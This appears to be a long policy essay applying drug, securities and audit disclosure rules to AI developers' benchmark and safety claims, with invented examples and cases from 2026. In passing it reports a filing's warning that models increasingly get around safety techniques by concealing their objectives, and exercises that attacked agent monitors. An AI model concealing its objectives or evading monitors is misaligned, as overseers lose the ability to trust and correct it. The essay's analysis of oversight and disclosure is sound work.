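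A drug's molecule also stays the same after approval, whereas AI developers replace models within months. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 in November. The FDA usually aims to review a standard new drug within ten months of accepting the application, and a review at that speed could end after the model had been replaced. Device law partly addresses this problem by letting a manufacturer submit a "predetermined change control plan", which lists the changes it expects to make to its AI and the tests each version must pass. The manufacturer can then update the device within those limits without a new application. This works for a stroke detector whose purpose stays fixed, but it would work less well for a chatbot that gains unplanned abilities with each release.

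The most serious obstacle to applying drug labelling rules to AI is that no agency approves developers' claims. The two medical cases show what an agency adds. Hospital software vendors had to fill in 31 fields that no official checked, and the government dropped the requirement within two years because it couldn't find anyone using them. Drug companies must give the FDA their protocols and patient data before they can sell a drug, so its reviewers knew that 36 of the 74 antidepressant trials had not clearly succeeded.

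## Disclosure to investors: what financial reporting teaches

The FDA approves claims about drugs in advance, but the SEC does not approve companies' claims to investors. Its staff read a share filing and ask the company questions without vouching for the numbers. Investors rely instead on rules about how companies present figures, and on the threat of lawsuits over misleading ones. AI developers also choose their own numbers without anyone's approval, so rules like those for investor disclosure may suit them better than drug labelling rules.

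### Adjusted profits

American companies calculate their official results under generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), common rules for what counts as revenue, cost and profit. Many also publish an "adjusted" profit that leaves out costs they consider unusual. In the 1990s, some used adjusted figures to present losses as profits. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. According to a guide from Free Writings (2025), a securities law site, the act sought to end misleading adjusted figures and make the rest easier to compare with GAAP results.

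Under the SEC's *Regulation G* (2003), a listed company that publishes an adjusted measure must also give the most directly comparable GAAP measure and a reconciliation, a table that explains the difference between the two. FindLaw's *Regulation G and Item 10(e) of regulation S-K* explains that the rule also covers spoken statements. In earnings releases, the GAAP figure must be at least as prominent as the adjusted one, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *The Role of Auditors in Non-GAAP Financial Measures and Key Performance Indicators*.

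Anthropic's results for the third quarter of 2026 show why investors want a reconciliation. Mowshowitz cites a Bloomberg report that put the company's adjusted operating profit at 11% of revenue. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the amended filing of 2 November gives revenue of $16,956 million and an operating loss of $567 million. That loss is 3.3% of revenue.

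Anthropic attributes the loss partly to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches donations. Adding those back gives a profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8.5% of revenue. Other adjustments, or an early estimate, would have to explain the remaining 2.5 points. Anthropic also blames $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice and high prices. Adding that back too would raise the margin to about 38%, but renting computers is an ordinary cost of running an AI company. SEC staff consider it potentially misleading to leave out normal, recurring cash expenses. The SEC's *Non-GAAP Financial Measures* adds that some adjusted measures are so misleading that even detailed disclosure of every adjustment would not fix them.

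A standard figure can be less informative than an alternative. For the first half of 2026, Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion under GAAP but an operating loss of only $693 million. According to Mowshowitz, the company's rising value had forced it to revalue notes it had issued to investors. Someone who saw only the net loss would have badly misjudged the business. Regulation G allows for such cases by letting companies publish their preferred measure if they reconcile it with the standard one.

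### Reconciling two benchmark scores

Regulation G does not apply to benchmark scores because they don't measure financial performance. The law firm Winston & Strawn (2024) notes that operating and statistical measures, such as unit sales or numbers of customers, also fall outside the rule. But a developer could copy its format by requiring anyone who publishes a score from an adjusted setup to print the standard-setup score beside it, just as prominently, and account for the difference.

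Larkfield, the invented developer, advertised that its model Nimbus solved 84.2% of a 500-task coding benchmark with extended tools and the best effort level. In the plain setup Nimbus scored 81.4%. A reconciliation might look like this:

| Nimbus, 500 coding tasks | Tasks solved | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard setup, default effort | 407 | 81.4% |
| Added by extended tools | +9 | +1.8 points |
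| Added by switching to the best-scoring effort level | +5 | +1.0 point |
| Larkfield's setup | 421 | 84.2% |

A customer who already uses the extended tools can expect roughly the first nine extra tasks. The last five are less certain, because Larkfield tried every effort level and picked the best, so some of the gain may be luck. Readers can also see from the table which score to compare with Rival A's 82.6%, which came from the plain setup.

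Unlike sums of money, the effects of test settings may depend on the order in which they are added. If the best effort level would have solved 409 tasks without the tools, and Larkfield had changed the effort first, the table would show two extra tasks from effort and twelve from the tools. A developer could choose the order that makes the feature it sells look best. It can avoid the problem by publishing all four scores (407, 416, 409 and 421).

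GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 would be harder to reconcile. At maximum effort, its score rose from 62.7% in the standard setup to 98.6% in the adapted one, but ARC Prize changed two settings together, so readers can't tell from the published results how much each contributed. Separating the effects would require rerunning the games with one setting changed at a time, which would cost thousands of dollars. By the reasoning of the SEC's staff, some adjustments, such as giving the model access to the answer file, should disqualify a score however well the developer explains them.

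### Metrics with a fixed definition

In January 2020, the SEC issued guidance on figures outside GAAP that are not adjusted profits, such as subscriber numbers. Deloitte's *Non-GAAP Financial Measures and Key Metrics* identifies this guidance as the main source on the subject. The SEC asked companies to define each metric, explain how they calculate it, and state why it is useful and how managers use it. A company that changes its method should consider disclosing the change, the reason and the effect, and recalculating earlier figures if investors would otherwise be misled. The guidance concerns the discussion of results in SEC filings. It covers non-financial measures, and the SEC's examples include the number of data breaches, so an AI model's failure rate could fall under the guidance if managers used that rate to run the business.

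Anthropic wrote in its registration statement that Claude Opus 5.5 reduced customers' costs per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5 (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). This figure needs a definition because an investor would want to know which customers and tasks the company measured, and whether "task" includes failed attempts.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the old model costs $1.00 per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time, while the new one costs $0.60 and succeeds 60% of the time. The cost per attempt has fallen by 40%, but the cost per successful task has fallen by only 10%, from $1.11 to $1.00. Nothing suggests that Opus 5.5 succeeds less often than Opus 5, but the sentence alone doesn't rule it out.

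Anthropic also reported in its October filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, a figure that Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) put in its headline. Infobae's "Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September..." (October 2026) reported that the code contributed per engineer each day was over 45 times the 2024 level. In Brazil, TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026) described this as productivity 45 times higher. More code doesn't necessarily mean more productivity, since a model can write a long program where an engineer would have written a short one. Anthropic would have made that mistake less likely by stating next to the number what it does and doesn't measure.

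A metric that a model helps to produce can also change because the model changed. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led about a quarter of the work on its next models. Anthropic's September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development gives figures of under 1% for February and 26% for August, based on ratings from its own models. If a company used a newer model as the rater in August than in February, some of the rise could come from the change of rater. To follow the SEC's guidance, the company would name the rating model, report how often people agreed with it, and recalculate the earlier months' figures with the new rater whenever it changed.

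### Chosen periods and missing costs

Investment advisers, like AI developers, have long been tempted to publish only their most favorable figures. A fund that did badly over five years, for example, may have done very well in recent months. The SEC's Marketing Rule, adopted in December 2020, requires advisers who advertise a portfolio's returns to give them for the past one, five and ten years, or for the portfolio's whole life if it is younger. Private funds are exempt from this requirement. An adviser who advertises gross returns must also show returns net of fees, at least as prominently and for the same period.

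The first case under the rule was against Titan Global Capital Management in 2023. Titan advertised "annualized" returns of up to 2,700% on a cryptocurrency strategy. The SEC found that it had extrapolated this figure from three weeks of hypothetical performance. A gain of about 21% in three weeks, repeated for a year, compounds to 2,700%. Titan settled and paid more than $1 million.

An AI developer's choice of starting point can matter nearly as much. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which its developer could accurately describe as about twice Opus 5.5's score or as more than 16 times the 2.5% that the best system scored in October 2025. A rule modelled on the advisers' would require a developer that advertises an improvement to compare the new model with both its previous model and its best model of a year earlier, on the same benchmark and in the same setup.

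Claims about AI tools have an equivalent of net returns too. Suppose a tool answers 100 questions for a company's staff and gets 80 right, and each right answer saves 30 minutes. The gross saving is 40 hours. If staff spend 5 minutes checking every answer and 10 minutes repairing each wrong one, they lose about 11.7 hours, so the net saving is 28.3 hours. A developer that advertised the gross saving would have to print the net saving next to it, along with the price of the tool.

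The Global Investment Performance Standards, a voluntary code from the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, prevent firms from leaving out their bad accounts. A firm that follows the code must group all its fee-paying accounts with the same strategy into a "composite". It must first report at least five years of results, or all of them if the strategy is younger, and build up to ten. The whole firm must comply, not just its best product. If AI developers had a similar code, Meta could still have tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, but it would have had to publish the average score of all 27 beside the best one.

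A company that falsely claims to follow a voluntary code can face legal penalties. ZPR Investment Management, a Florida adviser, claimed in magazine advertisements to comply with the investment standards but left out returns that they require. The SEC treated the claim as fraud, and a federal appeals court upheld most of its findings in 2017. MLCommons or ARC Prize can only withdraw a badge, but the SEC could also take action against a listed company that falsely claimed to have followed their rules.

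### What makes a statement to investors unlawful

The SEC's Rule 10b-5 prohibits false or misleading statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling securities. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it significantly changed the total mix of available information. Investors who sue under the rule must also show that the company acted knowingly or recklessly, that they relied on the statement, and that it caused their loss. The FTC does not have to show any of these to prove deception.

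Safety figures can be material under this standard even when the numbers are small. Matrixx told investors that its business was growing strongly while doctors were reporting that patients had lost their sense of smell after using Zicam, its cold remedy. Matrixx argued that a few cases without statistical significance could not be material. In *Matrixx v. Siracusano* (2011), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument, reasoning that doctors and regulators act on such reports without waiting for statistical significance, and that investors would too. An AI developer therefore couldn't dismiss a handful of serious incidents just because its test was too small to prove a pattern.

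Silence is usually lawful under Rule 10b-5. Macquarie Infrastructure owned a company that stored fuel, including a high-sulphur oil that a new international shipping rule would make much less useful. It did not discuss the rule's effect with investors, and its shares fell by about 41% in 2018 when it reported a drop in business. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that a pure omission does not breach the relevant part of Rule 10b-5, even if another rule required the disclosure, but a half-truth does. The justices illustrated the difference by comparing a child who never mentions eating a whole cake with one who says only that he had dessert.

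If Larkfield were a listed company and published no cyberattack results, investors could not accuse it of a half-truth. But Larkfield ran its test four times and published the results of 31%, 34% and 38% while leaving out the 62%, which is much closer to a half-truth.

Companies can also mislead with opinions. Omnicare, a pharmacy company, wrote in a registration statement that it believed its contracts with drug makers were lawful, and the government later sued it over payments from them. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't false just because it turns out to be wrong. It can still mislead if the company leaves out facts about how it formed the opinion and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. For example, a reasonable investor would assume that a company stating "We believe our conduct is lawful"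 had consulted a lawyer.

By the same logic, "we believe Nimbus is below our danger threshold" implies that Larkfield tested the model seriously. Larkfield gave its testers two days and no tools, and an investor would probably not expect so limited a test. The case also gives companies some protection, since the Court expects investors to know that companies weigh conflicting evidence before they form an opinion.

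### Forecasts and first share sales

A 1995 law gives listed companies a safe harbour for forecasts. Shareholders can't sue over a wrong forecast if the company labelled it as one and included meaningful warnings, or if they can't prove that the company knew it was false. If Larkfield were listed, it could announce that its next model will complete 95% of the benchmark, warn that training runs often disappoint, and be fairly safe from shareholder suits. The protection doesn't cover statements about the present, such as the current model's score, and the SEC can still bring a case over a forecast.

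Congress excluded initial public offerings (IPOs) from the safe harbour. A company selling shares to the public for the first time has no trading record and few outside analysts, so investors depend heavily on what it tells them. Judges may still excuse a forecast in an IPO document if the company included specific warnings with it, under an older doctrine that they developed and apply case by case.

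Buyers in an IPO also get a stronger right to sue. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, a company is liable for a material falsehood or half-truth in its registration statement even if it made an honest mistake. It is also liable for leaving out material facts that the SEC's rules require, so the limit in *Macquarie* does not apply. Directors, and the banks that sell the shares, can avoid liability by proving that they investigated carefully.

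Damages under Section 11 depend on the share price. Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 on 19 November 2026 (Associated Press, "Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever", November 2026). They fell below that price within a week (Thomas Terrats, "Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?", *Fortune*, December 2026), but by 4 December they were about 45% above it ("OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...", *Fortune*, December 2026). An investor who bought at $83 and still holds the shares has no Section 11 damages, even if the filing was misleading. One who sold at a loss in that first week could have a claim if the registration statement was misleading, but Anthropic could reduce the damages by proving that something else had lowered the price.

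Section 11 covers only the registration statement, so investors can make limited use of it against false benchmark scores. Anthropic, for example, advertised Fable 5.2's 41.3% score in a launch post for customers. A false figure there would usually fall under Rule 10b-5, which requires investors to show that the company knew the figure was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

Courts have applied Rule 10b-5 to documents that companies did not write for investors. Carter-Wallace advertised its epilepsy drug Felbatol in medical journals, and shareholders sued after doctors linked the drug to a fatal blood disease. In 1998 a federal appeals court in New York held that technical advertisements in journals could fall under the securities laws if market professionals used them to value the company. The shareholders lost in 2000 because they couldn't show that Carter-Wallace had known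 of the danger when it advertised. Analysts also read system cards, so a false figure in a listed developer's card could be securities fraud whether or not a court would call the card commercial speech.

### SEC cases over AI claims

The SEC's first two cases over exaggerated AI claims, in March 2024, were against investment advisers. Delphia had told clients that it used their data to train an AI that picked investments. According to the SEC, it had no such system, admitted this to SEC examiners in 2021 and kept making the claim. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and could not support the description. Delphia settled for $225,000 and Global Predictions for $175,000, both without admitting wrongdoing.

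Another case that year involved a false test result in an IPO. Kubient, an advertising technology company, went public in 2020 while promoting an AI tool that detected fake clicks. Its chief executive, Paul Roberts, claimed that the tool found fraud in customers' data, but Kubient had never run the tests. Roberts pleaded guilty to securities fraud, and a judge sentenced him in March 2025 to a year and a day in prison.

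Presto Automation, a listed company, sold software that takes orders at drive-through restaurants. The SEC found in January 2025 that Presto had claimed to eliminate human order-taking, though the vast majority of orders still needed human help. The SEC imposed no fine, partly because Presto was short of money. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, with misleading investors who had put in more than $42 million. Saniger had advertised that AI completed purchases, but prosecutors alleged that the true automation rate was effectively zero and that workers in the Philippines made the purchases by hand. Nate was a private company, so OpenAI's private status would not protect it from a similar charge.

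All of these cases concerned AI that barely worked or didn't exist. None depended on whether a real score came from a fair test setup. As of early December 2026, no SEC case against a leading AI developer over a capability or safety figure appears to be public.

Shareholders have brought some closer disputes. Upstart, which uses AI to decide who gets a loan, told investors that its model had a significant advantage over lending based on credit scores. Its shares collapsed in 2022 when interest rates rose and its loans performed badly. In 2023 a federal judge in Ohio dismissed the complaints about Upstart's vaguer statements but let those about the model's advantage go ahead, because investors could test that claim against the loans' performance.

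In January 2025 a federal judge in New York let investors in GigaCloud, which runs an online marketplace for furniture and other bulky goods, pursue a claim that its IPO documents overstated its use of AI. Apple shareholders sued in June 2025, alleging that the company had understated how long the improved Siri would take. That suit concerns the same delay as the $250 million settlement with iPhone buyers, so both investors and customers can sue over the same optimistic claim about AI.

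### Three versions of Anthropic's safety threshold

Anthropic revised what it told investors about its safety policy twice in 15 days, as Zinner (2026) recounts in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, an article in the newsletter Future Shock. The policy has a threshold for research that AI has dramatically accelerated. Anthropic meets it if it observes or expects its models to improve as much in one year as they would in two without significant help from AI, and if AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling in pace. Growth in staff or computing power alone doesn't count.

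In its first filing, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that it had previously failed to notice one in time, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. It also deleted a sentence saying that it had not designated any of its current models as exceeding the threshold.

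Anthropic's first version described failing to notice acceleration as a possibility, and the second discloses that it had already happened, a change that matters legally. In 2018 Facebook's shareholders sued over the company's warning that outsiders might misuse its users' data, when it already knew that Cambridge Analytica had done so. A federal appeals court ruled in 2023 that a warning could mislead investors if it presents a past event as only a possibility, and the Supreme Court let the ruling stand. That ruling would require Anthropic's new disclosure. Such corrections are worthwhile because liability under Section 11 depends on the text of a registration statement when it takes effect.

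Anthropic's determination of 10 November is an opinion about the future, so *Omnicare* is the closest guide. An investor would assume that the company made serious forecasts before announcing it. METR listed "forecasts of metrics for future models" among the material it could not describe because of Anthropic's redactions. Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. According to Zinner, Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Anthropic may have made serious forecasts, but readers can't check.

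The public version of Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR calculated that the figures in the private version imply a factor of 1.97. METR thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and at Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. "Less than 2" is true of 1.97, but a reader would hardly guess that the figure was so close to 2. If Anthropic had been publicly traded in August, a shareholder's lawyer might have called the phrase a half-truth. Anthropic could answer that the estimate was uncertain and that the report also described AI as a key factor in the faster trends.

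Investors may read the same threshold very differently from safety researchers. Mowshowitz's review of the filing describes AI that speeds up AI research as the core of Anthropic's business plan, and notes that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Reporting an acceleration factor of 1.97 as "less than 2" therefore understates what a safety researcher would see as a danger and an investor would see as good news. Securities law protects buyers mainly against inflated prices, so it discourages a developer from exaggerating acceleration in a share filing more than from playing it down in a risk report.

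Anthropic also warned investors that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline". It gave as reasons that the models increasingly perform its safety research and have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A customer who sees a low rate of bad behaviour in a system card would benefit from reading that warning beside it.

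SpaceX, which has owned the Grok developer xAI since February 2026, went public in June. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects OpenAI to follow next year. Regulation G and the duty to file regular reports will then apply to three of the leading American developers, as well as to Google's parent company and Meta, which have been listed for years. As of early December 2026, no shareholder suit over a capability or safety figure from Anthropic, OpenAI or SpaceX appears to be public.

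### Safety figures that don't move the share price

Sometimes a published figure about AI moves markets at once. In January 2025 Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day, after investors noticed how cheaply the Chinese developer DeepSeek appeared to have trained its models. DeepSeek had estimated the cost of one model's final training run at under $6 million and stated that this excluded earlier research and experiments, but many news reports left out that qualification. Most safety figures have no comparable effect. For example, correcting a model's hallucination rate from 2% to 4.2% might not move the developer's share price.

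Shareholders can lose a lawsuit over withheld safety information if the share price did not fall when the information came out, even if people were in danger. American Home Products sold drugs that doctors prescribed in the diet combination known as fen-phen, and its shareholders alleged that it had withheld reports linking the drugs to heart-valve damage. In *Oran v. Stafford* (2000), a federal appeals court in Philadelphia ruled against the shareholders. It held that the reports were immaterial because the share price had not fallen appreciably when the company published them. The company had by then withdrawn the drugs, and it eventually set aside about $21 billion for patients' injury claims.

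The SEC doesn't have to prove that anyone lost money, so it could act on a false safety figure before an accident. It would still have to show that the figure was material to investors. A developer could argue that investors care about revenue, not about how often its model flatters users or gives bad advice about medicines. Larkfield's invented figure for how often Nimbus agrees with false beliefs would probably escape securities law for that reason, even if Larkfield were listed.

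Unlike most listed companies, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, so it must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. In principle, a false safety figure could breach that duty without moving the share price. But the people it might endanger could not sue to enforce the duty unless they held enough stock. Delaware gives that right only to shareholders, who in a listed company must hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

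## Independent checking of developers' figures

Most rules on published figures only work if someone outside the company can find out that a figure is wrong. Customers, shareholders and regulators rarely can, because the developer holds the test records. Some developers now let outsiders examine their evidence, and Illinois will soon require large developers to do so. The value of these checks depends on what the checker is vouching for.

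### What a checker can attest

A checker can confirm that a developer calculated a number as described, for example by recounting the passes in the test logs. A checker can also rerun the test to see whether it gets the same number, which catches faults that a recount would miss. Judging whether the developer drew a sound conclusion takes more work, because the checker has to ask whether the test was hard enough, what the developer left out and whether other evidence contradicts the conclusion.

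Larkfield, the invented developer, published cyberattack scores of 31%, 34% and 38% for Nimbus and left out a fourth run that scored 62%. A recount would confirm the three published scores, and a rerun would probably produce similar ones. Only a checker who asked for every run could have challenged the conclusion that Nimbus was below the danger threshold.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The conclusion was probably right, but the argument for it was weak. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it fully. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests of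 the model.

### Testing, review and audit

An evaluator tests the model, a reviewer reads the developer's evidence and judges the argument, and an auditor compares the developer's records or conduct with a standard. One engagement often combines these jobs.

METR (2026) published a "predeployment evaluation" of Claude Mythos 5.1 that was mostly a review. Anthropic supplied the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and made an employee available for an interview. METR ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access. Anthropic could edit the summary, but METR approved the final text and disclosed the arrangement.

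Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote a narrower review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied only on Anthropic's own report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication but redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

Evaluators can also test a company's safeguards. METR's *Updates* lists two exercises in 2026 in which testers spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They found new vulnerabilities at both companies. Such exercises test a claim that monitoring works more directly than a review of the company's paperwork does.

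An audit needs a standard to check claims against. Benchmark owners such as MLCommons have written rules for scores, but most safety claims have no comparable standard. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to prove or disprove. Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, would rather have evaluators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Her objection has less force for simple figures, since an auditor could check today, for example, whether a model refused 97% of a fixed set of requests.

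### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

In the fullest recent check of a developer, METR examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing.

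Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems. METR also didn't ask to try the unreleased models, so its check too was largely a review, though of far more evidence than reviewers usually see.

METR based part of its estimate on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

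Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than rivals' models.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. The summary line of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) gives "around twice as quickly" but omits the range and the limit to well-specified tasks.

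*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR also collected a much higher figure from informal Slack polls. Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. A developer that advertised "12 times faster" would be reporting its poll accurately, but readers would probably take the figure as a measure of how much its research had sped up.

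METR compared this evidence with what Anthropic had told the public in August. Anthropic had written that AI made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported. The company was less certain in the private version of the same risk report. Its central estimate was just below a twofold speedup, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

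In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, even if they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's arithmetic was therefore fine, but its public statement was weaker. The uncertainty was too large for anyone to say confidently whether the true figure was above or below two. Anthropic deserves some credit for giving METR the private version, without which METR could not have made the comparison.

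In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (6 November 2026), Cotra concluded from METR's published assessment that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. She had not worked on the assessment or read the unredacted version. Four days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, but it cited expectations for future models rather than observations of current ones, so it is unclear from the announcement whether the July models had met it.

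### Who decides what to redact

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's text. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended on what was missing. At the top of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that it could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for them. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

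Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them because the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

This reason is plausible, since an account of how one company sped up its research could help others do the same. But it would also justify withholding almost anything on the subject, and Anthropic, whose claims METR was checking, decided what to withhold. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR compared redacted and unredacted drafts and found the redactions justified on balance. In 2026, METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it.

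*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that, under terms Anthropic announced in October, the company has no veto over METR's publication of its risk analysis. This improves on the earlier reviews, but a company that can redact the evidence still has much of the power a veto would give it.

Securities law is stricter about contracts that companies file with the SEC. A company may redact terms without asking first only if they are immaterial and it normally keeps them private, and SEC staff can demand the full copy. Under a similar rule for evaluators' reports, Anthropic could hardly have withheld the most important evidence.

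Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the assessment at all. He supports a call for Congress to subpoena Anthropic, which would let legislators see the evidence without giving it to competitors.

Cotra argues that outsiders should be able to read the evidence and judge it themselves, because otherwise they can't tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. She adds that companies learn about each other's safety methods mainly from published work. Her argument is strongest for evidence about monitoring, which could make every developer safer, and weakest for training data that would help rivals move faster. Publishing that data a year or two later might satisfy both sides, since it would have lost much of its commercial value by then.

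### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press story "OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks" (October 2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

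The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

No court or outside investigator appears to have established what the researchers shared or which rules applied. A company can reasonably limit what staff send to an evaluator, but it could also use such limits to punish staff who are too candid. SB 53's protection for safety staff who report dangers does not cover what they tell private evaluators. Developers could prevent some of these disputes by agreeing with the evaluator in advance, in writing, on what staff may disclose and to whom.

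Regulators may also make these conversations more cautious. The FTC's investigation of AI companies reportedly extends to METR, so employees may wonder whether the government could obtain what they tell an evaluator in confidence.

### Who pays the checker

Listed companies have long paid the firms that audit their accounts. Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms, approved the accounts of the energy company Enron until Enron admitted in November 2001 that it had overstated its profits for years. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. The total was well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but it mattered a great deal to the Houston office that served Enron.

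Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents, and in 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The firm stopped auditing listed companies that summer. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the business.

Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, companies still pay their auditors, but independent directors hire them, and auditors may not sell most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms and can fine them. Its inspectors found that 46% of the audits they examined in 2023 lacked enough evidence to support the auditor's opinion. The inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

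Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. In an experiment reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck part of their work. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their emissions. The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the central payment alone.

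METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment. It is supported by donors and announced about $71 million in new commitments in August 2026. But METR acknowledges on its home page that AI companies have given it access and tokens, which they normally sell. A developer that disliked METR's findings could also choose not to invite it back.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) proposes that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally, and names Accenture as one of the company's evaluators. Accenture announced a large partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to help businesses adopt Claude. Accenture is far too big to depend on that partnership, but Arthur Andersen was also too big to depend on Enron, and it still failed to audit Enron properly.

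Independent directors hire the auditor at a listed company. The nearest equivalent at Anthropic is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company and elects some of its directors. The trust can request an outside review of a risk report but had not done so by August, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

### Compulsory audits and levels of assurance

SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in their catastrophic risk assessments. A developer that involved none can comply by saying so. Before passing the bill, legislators removed a requirement for annual audits from 2030. Auditors would have reported whether the developer followed its safety protocol and where the protocol was too unclear to tell. Such a finding would have helped in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, in which OpenAI called its own framework ambiguous.

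Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (July 2026). Each developer still writes its own framework, so a company with modest commitments could pass easily, and an auditor's finding that it followed its framework would not show that the framework is adequate.

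After a full audit, accountants state that a company's accounts fairly present its financial position. A review involves less work, and afterwards they state only that they found nothing requiring a significant correction. Most outside checks of AI developers are closer to a review, but readers may trust them as much as an audit.

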